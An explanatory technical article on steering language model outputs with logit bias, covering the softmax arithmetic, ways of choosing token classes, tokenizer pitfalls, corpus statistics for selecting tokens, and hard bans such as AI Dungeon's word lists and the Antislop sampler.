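# Steering language model outputs toward or away from a concept by adjusting token probabilities

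## How a bias on token scores changes what a model writes

A large language model continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Software then picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Steering by token probabilities changes those probabilities before the software picks. To get politer replies, or a story without swearing, a user raises the scores of some tokens or lowers the scores of others, without changing the model itself. The method needs no training and very little computation. It appeared early in research on text generation and later became an ordinary setting in commercial interfaces.

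### From scores to words

A model writes in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but sometimes it is a punctuation mark or a piece of a word, as rarer words are split into several tokens. The vocabulary is finite, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts its size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

At each step the model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything it has generated so far, and condenses it into a long list of numbers, a vector. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

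P(v) = e^z(v) / Σ e^z(u)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the text "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Sampling draws one of these tokens at random in those proportions. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart that lands at random on a line, where each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. "All" covers the longest stretch, but the dart still misses it more than half the time.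 Greedy decoding instead picks the most probable token at every step.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax. At T = 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02; at T = 2, they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Because T is the same for every token, temperature can change how predictable a text is but cannot steer it toward or away from a concept such as politeness.

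### From a concept to a class of tokens

A concept here is any property of text that one might want more or less of, such as toxicity, formality, a particular language or expressions of doubt. No single logit corresponds to a concept, so steering through the logits requires choosing a set of tokens to represent it, called the token class. One then adds a number, called the logit bias, to the logit of each token in the class.

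Translating a concept into a class of tokens is a compromise. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) describes an attempt to make a chatbot ask more or fewer questions. The method could only handle properties of words, not of whole sentences, so it used a list of nine question words and the question mark. This partly worked, but lowering the scores of those tokens also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and raising them too far produced strings of question marks. The arithmetic below describes what happens to the class, and it holds exactly however poorly the class represents the concept.

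### What the bias does to the odds

Let C be the class, S the sum of e^z over the tokens in C, and R the same sum over all other tokens. Before any intervention, the next token belongs to C with probability P(C) = S / (S + R), so the odds in favour of C are S to R.

Now add b to the logit of every token in C. Each term in S turns from e^z into e^(z+b), which is e^b times its old value, so S becomes e^b S while R stays put. The odds are now e^b S to R: the bias has multiplied them by e^b. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

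P′(C) = e^b P(C) / (1 − P(C) + e^b P(C))

Tokens inside the class keep their proportions to one another, and so do the tokens outside it. A bias on a class that holds "please" and "kindly" makes both likelier by the same factor and has no bearing on which of the two comes up. (The formula assumes a temperature of 1. If the software adds the bias first and divides by T afterwards, the effective bias is b/T, so that +2 at a temperature of 0.5 works like +4.)

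Take a class with probability 0.01 at some step. A bias of +5 multiplies its odds by about 148 and raises its probability to about 0.60. A bias of −5 cuts it to about 0.00007. The same biases have quite different effects on classes that start elsewhere:

| P(C) before | b = −5 | b = −2 | b = +2 | b = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000007 | 0.00014 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.0014 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
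| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, provides figures for checking the formula against a real model. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave the token " Paris" a probability of 0.41. A bias of −1 lowered this to 0.20, where the formula predicts 0.21. The runner-up, the fragment "par", rose from 0.13 to 0.18 as it gained a share of the probability " Paris" had lost. The answer did not change, because " Paris" was still narrowly in front and Latitude had set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a bias has no visible effect until it changes which token ranks first, which here would have taken a bias of about −1.2.

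### Small chances over a long text

A class of tokens with a low probability at each step can still be likely to appear somewhere in a long text, because the model samples again at every step. If the class has a probability of 0.01 at each of 200 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or 0.87. A bias of −2 lowers the per-step probability to about 0.0014, a reduction of more than 80 percent, but the chance of at least one appearance in 200 tokens is still about 0.24. A bias of −5 lowers that chance to between one and two percent. Aboulalaâ uses the same reasoning to explain why plain sampling goes wrong. If implausible tokens together hold three percent of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain one.

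A mild bias is enough to make a concept rarer on average, but keeping it out of a text entirely requires a bias strong enough to push its probability at each step far below 1/N, where N is the length of the text in tokens.

The independence assumption is false for actual text because each token becomes part of the prefix for the next. One insult makes another more likely, so insults cluster, which lowers the chance of seeing any at all for a given average number. The probability also varies widely from step to step. Suppose the two appearances expected in 200 tokens at 0.01 come instead from four steps where the class has a probability of 0.5, with a probability of zero at every other step. The chance of at least one appearance is then 0.94, and a bias of −2 lowers it only to 0.40, rather than to the 0.24 calculated for a constant probability of 0.01. The figures above are best read as order-of-magnitude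 estimates.

### Close contests and settled ones

The table also shows that the effect of a bias depends on the class's starting probability. A bias of +2 raises a class from 0.5 to 0.88, a gain of 38 points, but raises a class at 0.001 by less than one point. For small b, the change in probability is roughly b × P(C) × (1 − P(C)), which is largest when P(C) is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as P(C) approaches 0 or 1. A moderate bias therefore mainly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities, and has little effect when the model already strongly favours one option.

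*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a fixed bias has more effect when several tokens have similar scores. The method marks machine-written text with a statistical signature by adding 2 to the logits of a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, chosen anew at each step. The favoured tokens have no shared meaning. After "Barack", the token "Obama" scores so far above the rest that the model picks it whichever half it is in. Where many continuations are about equally good, the model usually picks one from the favoured half. If the two halves had been equally likely before the bias at every step, about 176 of every 200 tokens would have come from the favoured half. The average in the paper's test was 159.5, compared with 100 for no bias, because at some steps the model had few real alternatives.

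The number of open steps, where several tokens are plausible, depends on the text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as it reasoned through competition mathematics problems. They measured the entropy at each token, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the candidates. Of more than a million tokens, about half had an entropy below 0.01, which in a choice between two tokens would mean that the favourite had a probability of about 0.999. A fifth exceeded 0.672, close to the value for a coin toss (0.693). The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas, while the high-entropy ones were often connecting words such as "however", "because" and "wait". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026)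 reports a similar pattern, with the least uncertain 60 percent of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy. Mathematics is probably an extreme case, and a story would leave more steps open.

This helps protect the text, since spelling and grammar are mostly decided in the settled steps, but a strong bias overcomes that protection. A bias of +2 raises a rival token's probability from 0.0013 to about 0.01, while a bias of +5 raises it to 0.16, which is high enough that the token soon breaks a word or a sentence. See and colleagues saw this when they favoured rare words to make their chatbot less bland. At a weight of 3 the chatbot added a sensible follow-up question, at 7 the sentence no longer made sense, and at 10 it produced a jumble of fragments from several languages. This kind of damage is called over-steering.

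### How it differs from other ways of steering

A logit bias changes token scores after the model has computed them. An instruction in the prompt acts earlier, by changing the prefix and therefore the internal activity that produces the logits, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. An instruction can also set conditions, such as being blunt about the code but kind to its author, which a fixed bias cannot do because it is the same at every step whatever the prefix. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. However, a bias takes up no room in the prompt and does not depend on the model following an instruction. An, Park and colleagues (2026) describe prompting as an indirect signal in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, because a model may seem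 to follow the instruction while its text lacks the property the user asked for.

Activation steering changes the model's internal state, usually by adding a vector to it, before the model computes any logits, so it requires access to the model's internals. Retraining goes further and changes the weights themselves. It requires data and computation, and its effects apply only to the model that was retrained. A logit bias leaves the model unchanged and can be omitted from the next request.

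### From poetry to a setting in an interface

Biasing token scores was called weighted decoding in 2017, when one of its first uses was writing poetry. *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) described a system that wrote poems on any topic and let users adjust them with sliders for sentiment, cursing, alliteration and other features. For each candidate word, the system added a weighted score for each feature to the language model's log-probability. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for all words, so this is equivalent to a logit bias. Words the user asked for got +5 and words the user wanted to avoid got −5. The system extended the highest-scoring partial lines instead of sampling, so a word with +5 could outrank a word up to 148 times as probable. In 71 percent of 62 test sessions, users rated at least one adjusted poem above the one from the default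 settings. Users may have favoured poems they had adjusted themselves, but 18 other users compared the default poems with the reported favourites and agreed with the original ranking in 72 percent of cases.

Baheti and colleagues used the technique for dialogue in 2018, to keep single replies related to the message they answered. See and colleagues applied weighted decoding to conversations of several turns in 2019. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) applied it to GPT-2 as a simple baseline for steering the topic of a text. It multiplied the probability of each word on a topic list by 11 before renormalisation, which is equivalent to a bias of about +2.4. Later work on dialogue often replaced the list with a trained classifier. In the version that *ECO Decoding* (2025) builds on, the classifier estimates how likely the reply is to show the wanted attribute if a given token comes next.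 The software then multiplies the token's probability by that estimate raised to a chosen power, which is equivalent to adding a bias to the token's logit and recomputing it at every step.

Commercial use began with GPT-3. About six months into its beta test, Latitude called logit bias an underused parameter and explained how AI Dungeon used it to let players ban words from their stories, such as "suddenly", which tended to come just before a player's character died. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page gives the range as −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's likelihood, and the extremes should ban it or force it. This agrees with the formula, under which a bias of 1 raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.027 and a bias of 100 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 × 10^43. An OpenAI help article uses a bias of +5 to get the word "microwave" into a sentence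 about reheating soup, and advises a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often. Such repetition is expected because the bias still applies after the word has appeared.

Cohen and colleagues still found the logit bias setting in the documentation of major hosted interfaces in 2026, though not every model accepts it. AI Dungeon has replaced banned words with written instructions. According to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, this was partly because newer models had stopped supporting logit bias and the bans no longer had any effect.

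## Choosing the tokens that stand for a concept

A logit bias acts on the tokens in a class, so the choice of tokens limits how well the bias can steer the output. A class can omit tokens that express the concept or include tokens that mostly mean something else. Coverage is the share of the concept's occurrences in ordinary text that use one of the class's tokens. Precision is the share of those tokens' occurrences that express the concept. Both depend on how often writers use each token, so a list of two hundred insults has poor coverage if it lacks the three most common ones.

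The share of a concept's probability that the token class covers limits how far a bias on the class can suppress the concept. Suppose the concept has a probability of 0.10 at some step, and the class accounts for 0.08 of it and contains no unrelated tokens. Banning the whole class leaves the concept with 0.02 of the remaining 0.92, or about 0.022. No bias on the class can push it lower, because the rest belongs to tokens outside the class. Precision, the share of the class's probability that belongs to the concept, limits how far a bias can promote the concept, because the bias leaves the proportions within the class unchanged. If 40 percent of the class's probability at some step belongs to unrelated tokens, even a very large bias produces the concept only 60 percent of the time.

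A short, clean list is often enough to promote a concept, since a text can sound polite with only a few of the available polite words. Suppressing a concept takes a long list, and each addition may also suppress words that don't express the concept. An and colleagues tested how much the choice of tokens matters by shuffling the scores in their token table while keeping the rest of their method the same. Accuracy fell by 25 to 46 percentage points.

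### Lists and keyword searches

The simplest method is to write a list by hand, as with See and colleagues' question words or the topic lists in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Such lists are usually precise because a person has looked at every entry, but their coverage is worse because people forget synonyms, slang and misspellings. In OpenAI's example of a prompt about making soup, the model may write "saucepan" when "pot" has a strong negative bias.

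A search of the vocabulary finds forms that a person would overlook. To make a reasoning model second-guess itself less, someone might search for every entry that contains "wait". The search returns "Wait", "WAIT" and "waiting", but it can also return "waiter", "await" and "Kuwait". Shorter keywords match more unrelated words. For example, "ass" matches "class", "passage" and "assistant". Requiring a whole-word match removes these but also removes "waiting", so a person still has to check the results.

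### What the tokenizer does to a word

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of strings, not words or meanings, and most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. The phrase "to be or not to be" therefore contains two different tokens for "to", the first without a leading space and the second with one. Capitalization adds more forms, so "The", "the" and "THE", each with and without a leading space, can take up six vocabulary entries.

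Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these forms in cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022. The tokenizer stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole. These words appear in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 appear in all six. A class with one token per word would miss most of the entries, although the lower-case form with a leading space probably accounts for most uses. OpenAI's example code for discouraging the word "time" looks up the token with and without a space, and OpenAI warns in the accompanying text that the word can still appear with a capital or as a sequence of other tokens.

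Adding every form of a word can reduce precision. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that tokens differing only in spacing, capitals or a plural ending made up 35 to 46 percent of the vocabularies they examined, which included those of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Small models trained with such tokens merged performed considerably worse, which suggests that the forms are less interchangeable than they look. One reason is that a token without a leading space is often part of a longer word. For example, "he" without a leading space can be a pronoun after an opening quotation mark or the last two letters of "breathe".

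Many words have no single token in some or all of their forms. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that cl100k stores as one token in one form and splits in the other. For example, it has a token for "together" with a leading space but splits the word without the space into "to" and "gether". Rare words are often split in every form. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may be split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks every word that begins with that token. A ban on "atonic" avoids this, but it takes effect only after the model has written "cat", which the model must then continue as some other word. The user wants to block "atonic" only when it follows "cat", but a fixed bias cannot depend on the preceding token.

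A token class also works only with the tokenizer it was built for. APIs identify tokens by number, and the same number stands for a different string in another vocabulary, so reusing a list with a new tokenizer can bias unrelated tokens without raising an error. Land and Meister propose a tokenizer, based on attempts to reverse-engineer the one in Anthropic's Claude, that marks word boundaries and capitals with separate symbols so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share one entry. A single bias would then reach most forms of a common word, though pieces of words could still have several entries.

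### Neighbours of a keyword

Word embeddings can expand a single keyword into a class of words. An embedding represents each word as a vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

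In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) used this measure to set the bias. They raised each word's log-probability by λ times its cosine similarity to the keyword, counting negative similarities as zero. With λ = 10, the keyword itself gets +10 and a word with a similarity of 0.6 gets +6. Words therefore belong to the class by degree, with no sharp cutoff.

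The test used GPT-2 and 50 sets of five unrelated common words. The model had 90 tokens to use all five words of a set. The table compares favouring the keywords alone with favouring their neighbours too. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Bias applied to | λ | Keywords that appeared | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
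|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| keywords only | 10 | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% |
| keywords and neighbours | 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| keywords only | 20 | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% |
| keywords and neighbours | 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

The wider class of tokens made the keywords themselves appear more often, probably because related words create a context in which the keywords fit. It also degraded the text far less at the stronger setting.

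However, words that appear in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. Opposites such as "polite" and "rude" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, so a class grown from "polite" can easily include "rude". That does little harm if the goal is a story about manners, but it defeats the purpose if the story itself should be polite. This kind of embedding also gives each spelling a single vector, which blends the senses of an ambiguous word. Pascual and colleagues proposed using negative similarities to steer text away from a concept, but they left detoxification to later work.

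### Counting tokens in two corpora

Labelled text can replace intuition for choosing tokens. One collects a corpus that shows the concept and another that does not, counts every token in both, and keeps the tokens that are much more common in the first.

To find the mannerisms of language models, Paech and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, respond to 2,000 creative-writing prompts. They then divided each word's frequency in the responses by its frequency in human writing. "Shimmered" was 2,882 times as common in the model's text, and the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common. Lists made this way differed between model families, so a new model may need a new list even if it uses the same tokenizer.

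A ratio this large is partly due to its tiny denominator, and a handful of additional Elaras in the human corpus would cut it sharply. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) examined this problem in political science, mainly by comparing the words of Democrats and Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's proportions from the other's put "to" and "and" among the most Democratic words and "the" and "of" among the most Republican, because very frequent words show the largest chance differences. Ratios instead favored rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the figure for "April" was 7.4, and words that only one party used had infinite ratios. A common remedy is to delete function words such as "the" beforehand, but this also deletes "her", which mattered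 a good deal in that debate.

Monroe and colleagues combine a log-odds ratio with a prior and then divide by the standard error. For a word w and two corpora A and B, the log-odds ratio is

δ = log [(y_A + α_w) / (n_A + α_0 − y_A − α_w)] − log [(y_B + α_w) / (n_B + α_0 − y_B − α_w)]

Here y_A is the number of times the word occurs in corpus A, n_A is the total number of words in A, and y_B and n_B are the same counts for corpus B. Each fraction is the odds of the word against all other words, so δ is zero when the word is equally common in both corpora and positive when it is more common in A. The term α_w comes from the Dirichlet prior, a standard way of stating in advance how frequent each word is likely to be. It works like adding α_w imaginary occurrences of the word to each corpus, and α_0 is the sum of α_w over the whole vocabulary. The prior keeps δ finite when a count is zero and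 pulls δ toward zero when there is little data.

The uncertainty of δ depends mainly on the two counts:

σ² ≈ 1 / (y_A + α_w) + 1 / (y_B + α_w)

The final score is z = δ / σ. It is large only when a word has a large difference and occurs often enough to make that difference reliable.

An and colleagues apply this score to tokens and set α_w to 0.01 times the token's count in both corpora together. Take two corpora of 10,000 tokens each, and a token that occurs 40 times in A and 10 times in B. Then α_w is 0.5 and α_0 is about 200. The log-odds ratio is log(40.5 / 10,159.5) − log(10.5 / 10,189.5), or 1.35, which means that the token's odds are almost four times as high in A. The variance is 1/40.5 + 1/10.5 = 0.12, its square root is 0.35, and z is 3.9. A token with counts of 4 and 1 has the same log-odds ratio, but σ rises to 1.10 and z falls to 1.2. Its fourfold difference could easily be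 chance. Other counts show how the measures disagree:

| Count in A | Count in B | Difference in proportions | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.0030 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 550 | 0.0050 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0004 | 4.62 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.0040 | 4.62 | 2.9 |

The difference in proportions favours the very common token, which occurs 600 times in A and 550 times in B. The log-odds ratio favours tokens that never occur in B, even one that occurs only four times in A. The z-score ranks both of these tokens below the one that occurs 40 times in A and 10 times in B.

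The last row shows a weakness of the z-score. A token that occurs 40 times in A and never in B is surely a better member of the class than one with counts of 40 and 10, yet its z is lower. The variance formula is reliable only when the counts are much larger than the prior, so it fails when a count is zero. Making the prior a hundred times as strong reverses the order, giving the first token a score of 3.6 and the second 2.4. Monroe and colleagues also preferred a substantial prior, which they based on word use across all Senate topics. That prior moved "the", "of" and "not" out of the twenty most Republican words on abortion and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

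Tokenizer variants also weaken the statistics by splitting a word's count. Monroe and colleagues counted word stems, which pools the different forms of a word, but a table for steering has a row for each token. If the 40 and 10 occurrences are spread evenly over four forms of a word, each form has a z of about 1.95, half the value for the pooled word. To avoid this, one can add up the counts of all forms, score the word once and give every form that score, at least where the forms really are the same word.

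The remaining choice is how high a token's score must be for it to join the class. A cutoff of 1.96 is conventional, but if 20,000 tokens are common enough to test and the two corpora do not really differ, about 500 will exceed it by chance. In very large corpora, even trivial differences can exceed the cutoff, because z grows with the amount of data. A sensible rule uses z to judge whether a difference is real and δ to judge whether it is large enough to matter. Monroe and colleagues also offer a Laplace prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero and leaves a short list of tokens, but it takes more computation.

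Statistics that compare two corpora cannot separate the intended difference from the others. If the polite examples come from customer service and the rude ones from a gaming forum, "refund" will look polite. "Bankruptcy" ranked as a strongly Democratic word on abortion because a Democratic senator had proposed amending a bankruptcy bill to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines. The association was real, but it came from a single episode. Some methods learn a bias from a reward instead of labelled corpora, but this can also pick up accidental associations.

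### Classes defined by script

When the concept is a writing system, a token's characters show whether it belongs. People usually build such a class to counter language confusion, in which a model slips into a language that nobody asked for. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the whole vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models into four classes: 94,666 tokens for Latin script, 27,658 for Chinese and Japanese, 10,355 for symbols and numbers, and 19,257 for all other scripts.

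Some tokens contain only part of a character. A computer stores a typical Chinese character as three bytes, and the tokenizer may split them. Zhang and colleagues infer the script from the bytes where they can and otherwise classify the token as a symbol. Their method never blocks symbols, so this choice favours precision over coverage.

*Smoothie-Qwen* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives uncertain tokens partial membership in a concept, with the aim of stopping Qwen models from drifting into Chinese. It identifies 26,153 tokens with Chinese characters, about 17 percent of a vocabulary of 151,643, and gives each a risk score of 1. Another 1,457 tokens are fragments. The software scores each fragment by joining it to randomly chosen tokens and counting how often the result is a Chinese character. A fragment that forms a Chinese character in 12 of 100 trials gets a risk score of 0.12.

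The software then multiplies each token's weights in the model's last layer by a factor that depends on the risk r:

S = 1 − (1 − m) × log(1 + (s − 1) r) / log(s)

The number m is the smallest factor allowed, and s determines how quickly the penalty rises with risk. At the recommended settings, m = 0.5 and s = 10, a Chinese token gets a factor of 0.5 and the fragment with a risk of 0.12 gets 0.84. Multiplying a token's weights by 0.5 halves its logit, whereas an ordinary logit bias adds a fixed amount. A logit of 20 falls by 10 and a logit of 6 by only 3, so the penalty is greatest where a Chinese token's logit is highest. Halving would raise a negative logit, but Ji and colleagues found that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly had positive ones.

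In a test with 1,000 prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the method raised the suppression score from 0.19 to 0.95 at the recommended settings, and to 0.99 with m lowered to 0.1. A score of 1 means no Chinese. Accuracy on Korean multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.710 in computer science and from 0.385 to 0.395 in industrial engineering.

The 1,000 prompts asked, in Korean, for the Chinese translation of a word, so users had requested the Chinese that the paper calls unintended and reports reducing by more than 95 percent. In free-form answers to Korean exam questions, where Chinese would have been an error, the unmodified model scored 0.995 and 0.990, and the modified one scored 0.995 and 1.000. The experiment shows that the class and the penalty can override a direct request, but the unmodified model's high scores left almost no room to show a benefit for users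 who did not want Chinese. Ji and colleagues list the inability to recognise legitimate requests among the method's limitations.

In one of their examples, the modified model was asked for the numbers one to three in Chinese and gave only the pronunciation in Latin letters, without the characters. The language was still Chinese, but its tokens were outside the class. The class also includes tokens used in Japanese, which shares many of the same characters. The list of character ranges in dnotitia's *Smoothie Qwen*, the description of a modified Qwen3-8B released with the method, even includes a block of punctuation that contains the Japanese full stop. Similarly, a Latin class cannot separate English from French, or either of them from most computer code. Zhang and colleagues add that people often mix scripts on purpose, for instance when a Chinese text mentions Python or a teacher explains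 a foreign phrase.

### Which concepts tokens capture well

Script and punctuation are the easiest concepts to capture because they are properties of the characters themselves. Whether a token contains an exclamation mark doesn't depend on the sentence around it. But a complete set of exclamation-mark tokens must include combined tokens, such as an exclamation mark followed by a closing quotation mark.

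Style is harder but often manageable. Formality and reading level come from many small choices between words of similar meaning, such as "purchase" and "buy" or "cannot" and "can't". A few wrongly chosen tokens do limited harm because no single word determines how the style comes across. But some features of style are sentence patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y", whose fixed words are all ordinary ones that the rest of the text needs. Paech and colleagues found this construction up to 6.3 times as often in model text as in human writing.

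Topics have more distinctive words, but no list of them is complete. A class for tennis would need the names of players and tournaments, many of which the tokenizer splits into pieces, and a writer can describe a match without using any word on the list. Ambiguous words cause the opposite problem, since banning "court", "serve" and "match" to avoid tennis also affects text about a trial, a restaurant or a box of matches.

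Stance, truth and intent are the hardest concepts to represent with a list of tokens. "The vaccine is safe" and "The vaccine is not safe" take opposite positions but differ only by "not", which isn't specific to vaccines. Suppressing "safe" makes both sentences less likely. No list of true tokens can exist, because "Paris" is a true answer to a question about the capital of France and a false one about the capital of Italy. Hostile words can also appear without hostile intent. A news report may repeat a threat in order to condemn it, and "nobody should call you an idiot" is a kind sentence that contains an insult. Sarcasm can express hostility in words that would each pass as polite, as in "thank you so much for ruining my evening".

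Stance shows up in single words when opposing sides use different vocabularies. In the Senate debates on taxes that Monroe and colleagues studied, Republicans attacked the "death tax" and Democrats defended the "estate tax", two names for the same tax. The side a word is associated with can change even if its meaning doesn't. While Bill Clinton was president, Republicans blocked his nominees for judgeships and Democrats demanded a vote. The parties swapped roles under George W. Bush, and "vote" became a Republican word. A class built from the earlier speeches to make text sound Democratic would have made it sound Republican a few years later.

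## Applying a fixed bias or a ban

After choosing which tokens to bias, the user must choose the strength of the bias. Latitude tried stronger biases in its test with the capital of France. GPT-3 had given " Paris" a log-probability of −0.88, and " Paris" was still the most likely token after a bias of −1. At −10, the answer changed to lowercase " paris", which GPT-3 writes as two tokens, " par" and "is". When Latitude suppressed " par" as well, the model answered "France is a country".

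The stronger bias on " Paris" therefore removed only a spelling, and the bias on " par" removed the correct answer. With both tokens gone, about 0.46 of the original probability was left, spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The largest single share belonged to " France", which had started at 0.019 and now held about 0.04, just ahead of " The". Greedy decoding picked it for that slim lead. (In Latitude's printed code for this last step, the bias on " Paris" is −1 instead of the −10 in the text. At −1, " Paris" would have kept a probability of about 0.25 and won, so the −10 must be right.)

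The log-probabilities also allow a closer check of the softmax arithmetic. A bias of −1 should give " Paris" a new log-probability of

−0.883 − 1 − ln(1 − 0.413 + 0.413 × e^−1) = −1.58

Latitude reported −1.61 for " Paris". Under softmax, the log-probability of every other token should also rise by the same amount, 0.30. The reported rises were 0.26 for " fr", 0.29 for " France" and 0.31 for both " The" and " par". The bias was not applied to those tokens, so the scatter must have another cause, perhaps small numerical differences between two runs of the model. The gap between the predicted and reported values for " Paris" is no bigger than that scatter.

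### When a bias becomes a ban

A bias of −10 effectively bans a token unless the model originally gave it a very high probability. It reduces the probability of " Paris" to about 0.00003, but a token that started at 0.9999 would still have a probability of 0.31. A bias of −100 is enough to ban a token in practice, whatever its realistic starting probability.

AI Dungeon applied a bias of −100 to words its players banned. For each word, the software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for single-token forms, ignoring case and trying the word with and without a leading space. It found three for "suddenly": " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The lower-case form without a space is not a single token. OpenAI's interface accepted biases for at most 300 tokens at the time, so a request could ban about a hundred words at three or more tokens each. The game's safe mode used the same mechanism, with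 separate lists of inappropriate tokens for different kinds of play.

### Words of several tokens

If a word was more than one token long, AI Dungeon lowered the probability of its first token. Latitude acknowledged that this could keep acceptable but rare words out of a story. "Catatonic", which splits into the tokens "cat" and "atonic", is an extreme case.

Software with access to the prefix can limit the ban on "atonic" to cases where the preceding token is "cat". This spares harmless words but still leaves "cat" in the output. Alternatively, the software can let the model finish the word, delete it, return to where it began and sample again with "cat" suppressed at that position only.

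Suppose that at some point in a story the model would write "catatonic" with probability 0.09, some other word beginning with "cat" with probability 0.01, and anything else with probability 0.90. The methods then give:

| Method | "catatonic" | Other words beginning with "cat" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Ban the first token | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Block the completing token | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
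| Back up and resample | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Removing "catatonic" and rescaling the other probabilities would give the other "cat" words a probability of 0.011 and everything else 0.989. Backing up comes very close to that. Blocking the token that completes "catatonic" makes the other "cat" words ten times as common as they should be, so a sentence about a patient in a stupor may include the word "cat" or a word that doesn't exist.

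Banning a long phrase has different weaknesses. Blocking the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" prevents the model from using the word "voice" at all. If the software blocks only "whisper" at the end of the phrase, the model can write "voice barely above a murmur", which is fluent but keeps most of the cliché.

### The Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues built their Antislop sampler on backing up and resampling. The software stores every token it generates along with the probabilities at that step, and it scans the text for banned patterns as it grows. When it finds one, it returns to the pattern's first token and lowers that token's probability:

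p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength s ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is effectively a hard ban. The rule is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23s at a single position. The sampler then applies a min-p filter, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, and draws again. If it draws the same token anyway, the software keeps the pattern and ignores it from then on to avoid a possible infinite loop.

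Because of this rule, a banned word can still appear when the model has no sensible alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user has banned "tapestry" at a strength of 0.2 and then asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still a twentieth as likely, so a min-p filter set at a tenth removes it. "Tapestry" is then the only candidate left, and the sampler picks it.

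The outcome is sensitive to the strength. At 0.23 "Mural" would pass the filter, and at 0.4 "Mural" would be five times as likely as "Tapestry". Yet Paech and colleagues recommend about 0.4, because in their tests it removed 90 percent of banned patterns from ordinary stories and still allowed a phrase when the prompt required the story to use it exactly three times. The model presumably gave the required phrases a much higher probability than it gives "Tapestry" in the example.

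The main experiment compared the sampler with plain token banning on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 graded 1,000 pieces of writing per condition for coherence, repetition, formatting and overall quality. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100. Putting a bias of −100 on the first token of each of 8,000 patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the text repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. The sampler suppressed all 8,000 patterns and scored slightly above the unmodified model.

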